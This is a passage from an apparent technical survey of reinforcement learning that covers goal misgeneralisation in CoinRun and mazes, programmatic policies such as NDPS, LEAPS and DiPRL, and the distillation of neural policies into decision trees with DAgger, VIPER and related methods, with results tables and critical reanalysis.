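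Suppose an agent chooses ten times between going right and doing something else, and goes right every time. An arbitrary policy that picks each option with probability 0.5 would do this with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Suppose also that the agent could have one of two equally likely goals, the right-hand end or a coin that lies off the route. An agent pursuing the end would take this path with probability 0.9, and one pursuing the coin never would. The probability that an agent pursuing one of these goals would take this path, p_agent, is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45. This is far above 0.001, so the agent is acting purposefully, and its goal is the right-hand end.

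The result depends on the choice of goals and policies and on their prior probabilities. Langosco and colleagues calculated these quantities only in a small grid world. For CoinRun they relied on the agents' behaviour, and ran further tests to check that the agents had learned to move right and not, for instance, to approach the tall wall beside the coin. They also found that the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, so saying that the whole network has one goal is a simplification.

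In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This is misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted it to seek lines. Training had given the agent no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered.

### Breaking the link in training

Adding training levels that separate the intended goal from its proxy can solve this problem, though adding more levels of the same kind does not. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it outside its usual position, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level.

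Agents in mazes needed more variation in the goal's location during training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with cheese in a region at the top right and gradually enlarged that region. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but kept using its usual location as a proxy until the region was quite large. There is probably no general rule for how much variation is enough to prevent this.

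The 2023 CoinRun paper proposes a different method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent trains on ordinary levels, then keeps learning on levels with moved coins, without any reward information from them. The paper reports that this agent generalised to the correct goal. But the method needs access to the changed levels, so it does not help with changes nobody anticipated.

Randomising the coin's position also requires someone to suspect that it matters. In Pong, the readable tree showed that the agent used the distance between the paddles, which gave the researchers reason to suspect a shortcut. The tree did not stop the agent from learning the shortcut, since SCoBots without guidance learned it from the game's reward just as the deep agents had. The repair did not require the tree either. The researchers deleted the opponent from the object list before training, which they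 could also do for a neural policy that receives such a list. They also report that agents no longer relied on the opponent when given an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball. Both repairs required a person who knew that the opponent's height should not matter. Someone without that knowledge could follow every step in the tree and see nothing wrong.

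## Policies written as programs

The SCoBots' decision trees were readable because people had chosen what the trees could test. Programmatic policies extend this idea by requiring the policy to be a program in a domain-specific language, a small programming language that people choose for the task.

### Reading two programs

A grammar sets out which programs a language allows. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, give the one for Karel, the grid world with walls and markers:

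- A statement is an action, two statements in a row, an "if", an "if-else", a "while" loop, or a "repeat" loop that runs up to 19 times.
- A condition is a perception or its negation.
- The perceptions are whether the squares in front, to the left and to the right are clear, and whether the agent's own square has a marker.
- An action is any of the agent's five, such as moving or turning left.

Any statement that these rules can build is a program. For example, this one follows the wall on the agent's right until it finds a marker:

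```
while no marker is present:
    if the right is clear:        turn right, move
    else if the front is clear:   move
    else:                         turn left
```

This program always reaches the marker in a maze with corridors one square wide and no detached walls. It doesn't refer to the size of the maze, so it works on a 100 by 100 grid as well as on an 8 by 8 one.

For the racing simulator TORCS, Verma and colleagues used a grammar that allows only "if" statements and PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID controller keeps a measurement near a target. It adds up three terms, one for the present error, one for the accumulated error and one for how fast the measurement is changing. Their algorithm found this policy for acceleration, slightly rearranged here:

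```
if TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001:   target = 0.44
else:                                      target = 0.40
acceleration =  3.97 × (target - RPM)
             +  0.01 × (sum of target - RPM over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the centre line, and RPM is a scaled reading of engine speed. The first two lines set a higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the centre. The next line speeds the car up when the engine is below the target, and the line after it corrects persistent errors. The last line resists sudden changes.

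Suppose the engine has been running steadily at 0.42. In the centre of the track, the program outputs about 0.08, so the car speeds up a little. Away from the centre, it outputs −0.08. If the engine has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term contributes −0.49 and outweighs the others, so the car eases off even in the centre.

A reader can see from these lines that the program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. Neither measures the road ahead, so the program does not slow down for a bend until the car has drifted or the engine speed has changed. The higher target also hardly ever applies, because TrackPos runs from −1 at one edge of the track to 1 at the other. This fits Verma and colleagues' finding that programs without any "if" were only 0.04 seconds a lap slower on the easier of two training tracks, though they were six seconds slower on the harder one. But a reader cannot tell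 from the lines why 48.79, which came out of an optimisation, is a good number.

### Why programs are hard to find

PPO improves a network by changing its weights slightly, which makes some actions slightly more probable. This works because a small change in the weights usually produces a small change in behaviour. Programs lack this property. If "right" becomes "left" in the first condition of the wall follower, the agent starts turning towards squares it has not checked, and no program lies halfway between the two versions. Moving the threshold in a test such as "speed > 0.3" usually has no effect, but it can change an action completely. The return, as a function of the program, is therefore flat in most places and jumps in others, so it has no useful gradient.

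Trying every program isn't practical either. Five actions give almost ten million sequences of ten actions, even without loops or conditions, and the only way to score a program is to run it. Most of the methods below make the search easier by guiding it with a signal that is smoother than the return.

### Copying a neural teacher

Verma and colleagues proposed Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), which starts from a trained neural policy and looks for a program that acts like it:

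1. Train a network to drive, and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
2. List simple program structures that the grammar allows, and fit their numbers so that each program copies the network's actions as closely as possible. Race the best few and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Race the current program for a lap, and ask the network what it would have done at each point.
4. Add these answers to the data. Among programs with a similar structure, find the one that now copies the network best.
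5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Copying the network is an easier target than reward because each action can be checked separately, while the reward for a lap combines the effects of thousands of actions. Step 3, borrowed from the DAgger algorithm, is necessary because a slightly wrong program soon gets into positions that the network never visited. Verma and colleagues tested the method with parts left out. The table gives lap times on the two training tracks, and a dash means that 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish the race.

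| Policy | G-Track-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54 | 1:49 |
| NDPS program | 1:01 | 2:38 |
| Program found without the teacher | 2:07 | – |
| Program found without step 3 | – | – |
| Program found without the restricted grammar | – | – |

The programs were slower than the network they copied, by almost 50 seconds on Aalborg, but they steered more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When each of the two sensors the programs relied on had a 50% chance of failing, the network crashed after 21 metres on G-Track-1 and the program after 1,976.

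Verma and colleagues also proved properties of the programs with standard verification software. One proof shows that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, acceleration cannot jump by more than 0.49 from one step to the next. No verifier then available could check their neural network, which had three layers of 600 units, in a reasonable time. The proofs cover only the program's output, so they do not show that the car stays on the track.

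A program may be unable to express what the neural network it learns from does. PROPEL, which Verma and others published in 2019, tries to prevent this. Rajabpour and colleagues explain that it trains the network not to move too far from what a program in the language could do.

### Searching for programs by reward

Trivedi and colleagues' system, LEAPS (Learning Embeddings for Latent Program Synthesis), does not use a teacher. It first generates random programs from the grammar of the Karel language and trains one network to turn each program into a list of numbers and another to turn the list back into the program. Additional training objectives give similar lists to programs that behave similarly. To solve a task, LEAPS draws a batch of lists, decodes each into a program and runs it. It averages the lists that produced the best programs, draws a new batch around that average, and repeats.

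The decoder still produces discrete programs, so the return can jump between neighbouring points on the map, even though the map is meant to make small steps possible. Carvalho and colleagues suspected that the map was no easier to search than the programs themselves, and they tested this with hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods. Their algorithm generates a random program and makes 250 variants of it, each by replacing a random part with a new one generated from the grammar. If a variant earns a higher return, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise it restarts from another random program, up to a limit of one million programs.

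Hill climbing matched or beat LEAPS on all ten Karel tasks. It also matched or beat HPRL, a later system that combines several programs from a learned map. The table shows average returns, out of a maximum of 1, for the six tasks on which LEAPS did worst.

| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Hill climbing on programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanHouse | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
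| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

In DoorKey, the agent earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a door, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal behind it. The search gets stuck on programs that only pick up the marker, because nearly every small change to them earns the same or less. Carvalho and colleagues confirmed that the learned map contains programs that score more than 0.5, so the search had failed to find them. They then ran hill climbing from 10,000 starting points on the map and 10,000 among the programs themselves. It was at least as likely to reach a given score among the programs as on the map, and often much more likely. Yet neighbouring programs behaved about as similarly in one space as in the other. LEAPS trains its map to place similar programs together, but this is evidently not enough to make a space easy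 to search.

The choice of search algorithm mattered as well. A different search on the learned map, which kept track of its 16 best candidates, also scored 1.00 on Seeder. All these scores come from the same small grids used for the search, so they measure how well each method finds programs, not how well those programs work on larger grids.

### Loops as state machines

Some tasks need the same manoeuvre several times. To get out of a tight parking space, a driver goes forwards while steering left, then backwards while steering right, and repeats this until the car in front is out of the way. Rajabpour and colleagues describe how Inala and others, in 2020, wrote such a policy as a state machine. The machine has a few modes, each with a fixed action, and conditions for switching between them. For example, it switches from "forwards and left" to "backwards and right" once the distance to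 the car in front is at most 0.30. A smaller space requires more switches, but the number does not have to be set in advance.

The method of Inala and others learns the machine by alternating between two components. The first searches for a loop-free sequence of actions that gets the car out and stays close to what the current machine would do. The second groups similar stretches of these sequences into modes and searches for conditions that reproduce the switches between them. The sequences must stay close to the machine's behaviour because an arbitrary solution might contain no repeating pattern for the machine to learn.

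### Making programs differentiable

Qiu and Zhu took a different approach in 2022, which Hu and colleagues describe and build on. They made the program itself smooth during training. A test such as "is this score above zero?" normally sends the policy down one branch. In their version, called π-PRL, both branches count, with weights that depend on the score. At a score of 0 each branch has a weight of 50%, and at a score of 2 the "if" branch has 88%. The structure of the program is also undecided at first. Wherever the grammar allows a choice, such as ending with an action or adding another "if", each option has a probability. The policy is an average over all the options:

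π(a | s) = sum over program paths ζ of P(ζ) × π_ζ(a | s)

Here P(ζ) is the probability of one path through the grammar's choices, and π_ζ is that path's contribution to the probability of each action. Every part of this formula is differentiable, so an algorithm such as PPO can train the policy directly from reward.

However, the result is a blend of many programs, so it can't be read as a program. After training, Qiu and Zhu's method therefore keeps only the most probable option at each choice, but the deleted options may have contributed to the policy's performance. Hu and colleagues measured the resulting loss in performance on simulated robot tasks. The table shows average rewards over three runs.

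| Task | Blend | Program extracted from it | After further training | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |
| Pusher2D | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 |

Their own method, DiPRL, reduces the damage by adding a penalty for the entropy H of the probabilities P(ζ). Entropy is zero when one path has all the probability, so the penalty pushes the blend towards a single program while training can still repair what is lost. The reasoning is short. If the most probable path has probability p, deleting the others removes 1 − p of the total. Entropy is always at least −log p, from which it follows that

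1 − p ≤ 1 − e^(−H) ≤ H

If two paths have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 and the extraction discards 0.4 of the probability. At 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 and the extraction discards only 0.01. The resulting loss of return is at most H × Δ/(1 − γ), where H is the entropy, Δ is the largest difference in value between what the extraction keeps and what it discards, and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 100 × H × Δ, so the guarantee is weak unless the entropy is very small.

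DiPRL did better than the extracted programs on all three tasks, but the comparison used only three runs, and some of the older method's results varied by hundreds of points. On Ant CrossMaze, DiPRL's program still scored lower than the blend, so requiring a single program reduced performance there.

For CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DiPRL found a program with one "if". It pushes left if

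−0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × speed − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular speed > 0

and right otherwise. It achieves the maximum score of 500. It is also a neural network with a single unit, which shows how thin the line between programs and networks can be. Hu and colleagues' language has no loops, and they leave it to future work to test whether people understand the programs better than the alternatives.

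### The generalisation claims, tested again

The main evidence that programs generalise better than networks comes from tests in environments they were not trained on. Verma and colleagues raced each policy on two new tracks. The programs finished on all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. Trivedi and colleagues moved programs from small Karel grids to grids of 100 by 100 squares. Their programs for climbing stairs and escaping mazes still worked perfectly, while networks that saw the whole grid scored zero.

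Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the comparisons with differently trained networks. In TORCS, they suspected that the programs had coped with sharp bends because they drove slowly. The reward at each step is

β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1. When the car points straight along the track, the reward is then V × (1 − |d|), so driving faster pays anywhere between the edges, if they are at d = −1 and 1. Rajabpour and colleagues used β = 0.5. Now driving faster pays only in the middle half of the track and costs reward nearer the edges, which teaches the network to be careful.

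They trained 30 networks with this cautious reward on G-Track-1 and 15 on Aalborg. Thirteen of the G-Track-1 networks and four of the Aalborg networks learned to complete a lap. The table shows average lap times and, for the cautious networks, the share of the successful ones from each training track that also completed the new track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
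|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

This shows that some networks trained on one of these tracks can drive the others, but not that networks do as well as programs. More than half of the networks never learned the training track, although anyone could find and discard these failures without a new track. About a quarter of the networks that did learn G-Track-1 then failed on G-Track-2, and no one could have identified them from the training results.

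Slow driving does not seem to be the whole explanation either. On G-Track-1, the programs were 16 seconds a lap faster than the cautious networks, and they still finished both new tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would stop generalising if a better search made them faster on the training tracks. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Their Karel result is stronger. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the programs' perceptions instead of the whole grid, plus the agent's last action as a minimal memory. On a staircase, for example, the surroundings can look the same on the way up and down, but the last action distinguishes the two. The table gives average returns on grids of 100 by 100 squares after training on small ones.

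| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, perceptions and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The small network solved four of the five tasks on large grids and did better than the LEAPS programs on two of them. Even on the small grid, it never mastered Harvester, where the agent has to pick up a marker from every square.

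Restricting the input was not enough by itself. Trivedi and colleagues had also tried giving only the perceptions to a network with a learned memory, which solved all the small mazes but scored 0.04 on large ones. Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the difference to their network being simpler and easier to train. They also trained on every combination of starting and goal positions where that was feasible, which may have helped.

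In the parking task, neither kind of policy was reliable. The training spaces measured between 12.0 and 13.5 units and the test spaces between 11.0 and 12.0. Each policy attempted 100 training spaces and 100 test spaces.

| | State machines | DQN networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 training spaces | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
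| Policies that solved all 100 tighter spaces | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The state machines had a much smaller generalisation gap than the networks, a drop of 10 percentage points against 68. But their gap is small mainly because most of them could not park in the first place, and in the tighter spaces the two kinds of policy had nearly the same average. The best argument for the state machines is that two of them parked in every space, which no network did. Someone who needs only one good policy and can train 30 would choose the state machine.

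### Expressible and discoverable

In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a version of their paper for ICML 2026, Rajabpour and his co-authors set out two conditions for a type of policy to generalise out of distribution. A generalising policy must be expressible, meaning that some program in the language, or some setting of the network's weights, behaves correctly on the new levels. It must also be discoverable, meaning that the training method can find it. They argue that programs and networks were about equally expressive in these benchmarks, and that their changes to the reward and inputs helped training find policies that were already expressible.

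The conditions can conflict, because a language that expresses more programs can be harder to search. Verma and colleagues' full language contains every program that their restricted grammar allows, and many more, yet the search found nothing in 12 hours when it used the full language. A proof that good programs exist therefore does not show that they can be found. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, proves that optimal programs exist for two-dimensional grid worlds in a language built around subgoals, and gives upper limits on their length, but leaves open whether an agent that learns from reward would find them.

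The distinction is useful, but making a generalising policy "discoverable" is difficult. As in Ghosh and colleagues' zookeeper example, a training method can search only for a policy that scores well on the training levels, not for one that generalises. A more thorough search may make generalisation worse. In TORCS, the networks that drove the training tracks fastest were the ones that crashed on other tracks.

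### A language model writes breadth-first search

The familiar benchmarks may be too easy for networks to show an advantage for programs. Rajabpour and colleagues propose tasks that need an organised memory, such as a list of places still to explore. Their example is a Karel maze with corridors two squares wide, where the wall-following program above can fail. If the agent starts with open squares on its right, it turns right and moves, finds its right clear again, and keeps going round in a small circle.

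They trained 30 networks with memory on mazes of 20 by 20 squares. For the programmatic policy, they used FunSearch, in which a language model writes a program, the program is run and scored, and the model then tries to improve on the best attempts. Language models can write in a general language such as Python, so nobody has to design a small language, and their training data includes many programs. After 21 rounds, the model had produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that examines all squares one step from the start, then all squares two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. This program solved every test maze, including those of 100 by 100 squares. The networks averaged 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones.

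This is weak evidence about programs and networks because FunSearch ran only once. The networks also failed on the mazes they had trained on, so their scores on large mazes are poor evidence of how well they generalise.

The larger problem is that the two policies had different information. Breadth-first search examines a square in one corridor and then a square in another. An agent that has to walk from square to square can't explore a maze this way, as Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge. The program avoids this problem by searching a map. The instructions to the language model explain how to read the positions of every wall, the agent and the goal, and the program uses these to compute a route before the agent moves. The networks appear to have sensed only the squares around them, whereas the networks in the original Karel comparison had seen too much. A fair test would give both policies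 the map. Networks may do better at that than this result suggests, since the Sokoban network learned to plan from reward when it could see the whole board.

It is also doubtful whether the task needs breadth-first search. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal by any route, not only the shortest. If the walls all connect, an agent could probably reach the goal by walking to the nearest wall and following it.

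Unlike the other methods, the language model did not discover its algorithm from reward. Breadth-first search is a standard topic in introductory algorithms courses and will have appeared many times in the model's training data. Such programs can still be useful, since they can be short, readable and correct for mazes of any size, but the credit for generalising belongs largely to the people who invented the algorithm.

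### How much people supply

The same question arises for programs in small languages such as Karel. Karel's perception "the front is clear" was designed to mean the same thing on a grid of any size, and a network given the same perceptions as the programs also generalised. Most of the generalisation in Karel therefore seems to have come from the primitives, and little from the program form.

Much of the readability may also come from the small number of possible inputs. Four yes-or-no perceptions and five possible last actions allow only 80 combinations, so one could run Rajabpour and colleagues' network on all of them and print the policy as a table with 80 rows. The table would be less elegant than a four-line program, but a person could look up any action in it in seconds. A network that takes in the whole grid has too many possible inputs for such a table.

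*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) provides a case where we can estimate the contributions. Its programs schedule jobs on factory machines. People supplied five quantities that the programs can test, such as the share of machines that are free, and five established rules that they can apply, such as "do the shortest operation first". Each program decides which rule to use when. The results below are for the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, and show how much longer each schedule took than the best one known.

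| Method | Excess time |
|---|---|
| Best single rule, "most work remaining" | 8.3% |
| Rules chosen at random | 12.6% |
| Rules chosen by a neural network | 7.1% |
| Rules chosen by a random program | 18.9% |
| Rules chosen by a learned program | 1.0% |

An existing hand-designed rule, with no learning, came within 8.3% of the best known schedule. The learned program closed most of the remaining gap. The network had the same quantities and rules available but barely improved on the best single rule, so the program, or the way the researchers searched for it, made a real difference here. The researchers suggest that the network struggled because it received a reward only at the end of each schedule. They trained a separate policy for every problem, so the result shows how well programs solve a given problem but doesn't test whether they generalise to new ones.

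These programs also show the limits of good names. One of them applies the rule "most work remaining" if

1.00 + 0.79 × load balance − 0.84 × free machines + 1.20 × available operations − 0.84 × job balance − 1.84 × operation balance > 0

A factory manager could struggle to say when the condition holds, even though every quantity has a name and a definition. Hu and colleagues themselves used a language model to put the program into words. They write that they limited their programs to a depth of four because large ones are hard for people to understand.

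In TORCS, people supplied the programs with the PID controller, which engineers have used for decades to keep machines steady. Nobody has yet given a network PID controllers in these experiments, for instance by having it choose their targets instead of setting the steering and acceleration directly. If such a network also finished the new tracks with the original reward, the success attributed to the programs would be due to the controllers.

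## Distilling a network into a simpler policy

NDPS found its racing programs by distilling a neural network, which means training a student policy to choose the same actions as a teacher policy. Some researchers distil a network into a decision tree or a list of rules, so that people can read the policy or software can check it. Others distil it into a second network of the same kind, because the copy sometimes gets more reward on new levels. The readable students and the students that generalise better are different policies, so success with one kind is not evidence that the other will work.

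### Why recorded play is not enough

The simplest way to copy a policy is behaviour cloning, which records the teacher playing and then fits the student to the recorded pairs of states and actions. But the recordings contain few of the situations that follow a mistake, because a good teacher rarely gets into them.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this in Super Mario Bros. Their teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The recordings therefore didn't show what to do when Mario was right up against one, and the cloned student often got stuck there. More recordings didn't help because they showed the same early jumps.

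The damage can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits, and each step can cost at most 1. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After a mistake, the student may be lost for the rest of the episode, which can cost up to T. This gives the bound

extra cost of cloning ≤ T²ε

If episodes last 100 steps and the student disagrees with the teacher in one of every 1,000 states, the student has at most a 10% chance of making a mistake in an episode, but the bound on the extra cost is 10.

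Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), from which NDPS borrowed its repeated laps. DAgger lets the student make its mistakes during training, collects the teacher's answers for the states the student reaches, and adds them to the training data for the next student. After several rounds, researchers keep the student that performs best in validation.

Early students still got stuck against obstacles, but this added those states to the data, so later students learned to get out of them. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, a cloned student kept falling off no matter how many laps of human driving it learned from. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the student stopped falling off. Asking the teacher what to do in the states the student reaches takes up a human's time, but it takes little computation when the teacher is a neural network.

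For DAgger, the bound becomes

extra cost ≤ uTε + a constant

Here u is the largest loss that one mistake can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, and ε now measures errors in the states that the student visits. If the teacher can always recover with a loss of 5, the first term in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. But ε may be larger than before, because a small tree now has to be right in more kinds of situation. If a mistake is irreversible, as when a balanced pole falls over, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

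Later theory has weakened this contrast. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that querying the teacher gives no advantage over cloning in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that cloning with the logarithmic loss can need no more data for long episodes than for short ones, provided that the total reward has a fixed range and the class of policies is not too complex. The quadratic bound therefore describes what can happen, as it did with the Mario student, but not what always happens.

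### Which mistakes matter

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. This is wasteful for a small tree, which can't get everything right. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a version of DAgger that gives each state a weight:

weight of s = value of the best action in s − value of the worst action in s

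The values come from the teacher's Q function. Suppose a robot is walking along a cliff path, and the student is a decision tree with only one yes/no test. The tree can check for a puddle or the cliff edge ahead, but not both.

| What is ahead | Times recorded | Teacher's action | Value of going straight | Value of turning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 80 | straight | 10 | 9 | 1 |
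| Puddle | 15 | turn | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Cliff edge | 5 | turn | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A tree that checks for puddles differs from the teacher in only the five cliff-edge states, while a tree that checks for the edge differs in the 15 puddle states. DAgger would pick the puddle test, and the robot would walk off the cliff. With VIPER's weights, the puddle test has an error of 5 × 10 = 50 and the edge test an error of 15 × 1 = 15, so VIPER picks the edge test and the robot walks through the puddles instead.

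VIPER applies the weights by drawing a new training set in which states with large weights appear more often. In this example, the cliff edge would make up about a third of the draws instead of 5%. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm then fits a tree to the new set. Bastani and colleagues prove that weighting mistakes in this way removes the factor u from DAgger's bound, but the proof does not cover decision trees, for which VIPER is a heuristic.

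Some teachers, such as those trained with PPO, have no Q function. For these, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action. This seems a poor substitute in some cases, because a network can give one action a very high probability in a state where the choice of action barely affects the return.

### What VIPER's trees could do

Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that software could verify. The table shows their main results. A tree's nodes include both its tests and its leaves.

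| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | Teacher's score | What they verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, from object positions and movements | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far the input can change before the action does, at five states |
| Toy Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps in a simplified model |
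| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | – |

In Atari Pong, DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20 out of 21, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. VIPER's trees are still not the best possible for their size, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

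In toy Pong, the tree scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network handled this position correctly, so copying it into a tree had introduced the flaw. The network may have flaws elsewhere, since the researchers had no way to verify it. They tried two separate fixes for the system, adding one test at the top of the tree and making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, the verifier proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, assuming that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and has a minimum vertical speed.

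The cart-pole proof is much weaker because it covers only ten steps of a 200-step episode. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the pole would settle upright, but found that it did not under either the tree or the network. Both had learned only to keep it from falling, which was all the reward required. They did prove that the pole would settle under a tree that copied a conventional controller, but only for small disturbances and an approximate model of the physics.

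Only the smallest of these trees are readable. A tree of 769 nodes has 384 tests, and one of 9,757 nodes has 4,878.

### Smaller trees that people can edit

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presented INTERPRETER, which limits trees to between 16 and 64 nodes. It deletes inputs that never change, which reduces Seaquest's state from 172 numbers to 54. It then adds the difference between every pair of remaining inputs, so that one test can check, for example, whether a ball is above a paddle. After a DAgger loop, it prints the best tree as a Python program.

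With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. They did not match the teacher in Tennis, and they failed to control two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper. Without the pairwise differences, no tree came close to the teachers on the Atari games, which is consistent with what happened to SCoBots' trees when their relations were removed.

Kohler and colleagues also tested VIPER's weighting and found no benefit from it. On Atari Pong, weighted and unweighted trees of the same size scored about the same on average. They suggest that the discrepancy with Bastani and colleagues' results may come from inaccurate action values in their teachers, from the pairwise differences, or from their limit on leaves. The logic of the cliff example still holds, but VIPER's tenfold saving may not carry over to other setups.

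The best argument for these trees is that people can repair them. One in six of the tests in a Pong tree used the opponent's height, the shortcut described earlier. Kohler and colleagues replaced "opponent's height" with "ball's height" in the program, and the tree kept its score both in the ordinary game and when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. In Seaquest, where rescuing divers earns no reward, they added a line that makes the submarine go up once it has picked up a diver. The submarine then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. Neither repair needed retraining, but, as with SCoBots, someone had to know what the policy should do.

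In one study, 19 machine learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy highest among four methods for explainability, interpretability and trust. But Towers and colleagues found that people's own judgements are a poor guide to how well they understand an agent.

Pruning is another way to get a smaller tree. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and count how often the policy uses each node. Their algorithm removes the least-used nodes in batches and runs the policy again after each removal. If the return drops too far, it restores the batch and tries smaller batches. This check is needed because some rarely used nodes are crucial, such as the one that tests for the cliff edge.

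For a simulated lunar lander with continuous controls, the results were uneven:

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |

The tree's return fell and then rose as the tree shrank, which is odd, but luck may account for some of the pattern because the returns had standard deviations of between 91 and 164. If the figure for 32 leaves is roughly right, a tree with one thirty-second as many leaves would earn only about a tenth less than the teacher. On harder tasks, even the unpruned trees earned much less than their teachers. The tree for the half-cheetah earned 5,023 against the teacher's 8,898, although Kohler and colleagues report matching their teacher on that task with a far smaller tree.

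### Rules for continuous actions

Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree gives a single fixed action, but a robot's motor can take any force within a range. A tree therefore needs many leaves to approximate a smooth response, which is one reason the half-cheetah's tree needed 9,757 nodes.

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, put a linear formula in each leaf instead. Their algorithm splits the states with tests on weighted sums of inputs, fits a formula to the teacher's actions in each region, and merges neighbouring regions if a single formula does nearly as well for both. It runs inside a DAgger loop. For a version of MountainCar with continuous acceleration, it produced just two rules:

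- in one region, acceleration = 0.8 × position + 0.4
- everywhere else, acceleration = 0.6 × position − 0.5 × speed − 0.9

These rules performed as well as the network. Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's returns matched or exceeded those of other rule and tree methods, except for a small, statistically insignificant deficit on the half-cheetah. Its models were also usually smaller. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues judged readability by model size and ratings from six language models, and left a human survey for future work.

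They also used the rules to look for weaknesses in the teacher network. A walking robot should usually respond to a stumble to the left with the mirror image of its response to a stumble to the right, so they reflected a rule, let it override the network in the mirrored region, and checked whether the return went up. The largest improvement for a pole with two joints was 5.0%. This figure is partly luck, since it is the best of many random reflections, but it is a rare example of using a readable copy to find a change to the original network.

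### What a copy explains

An engineer who replaces the network with the tree can read exactly how the policy chooses actions, because the tree is now the policy. If the engineer keeps the network and uses the tree only to understand it, the tree is one of the after-the-fact explanations that Lipton warned about, and it explains the network only where the two agree.

Researchers usually measure how closely the student matches the teacher by its fidelity. For discrete actions, this is the share of states in which the student chooses the teacher's action. For continuous actions, they typically use the average squared difference between the two policies' actions. Both measures depend on which states are included, because the student may match the teacher closely in states the teacher visits but poorly in states the student reaches through its own actions.

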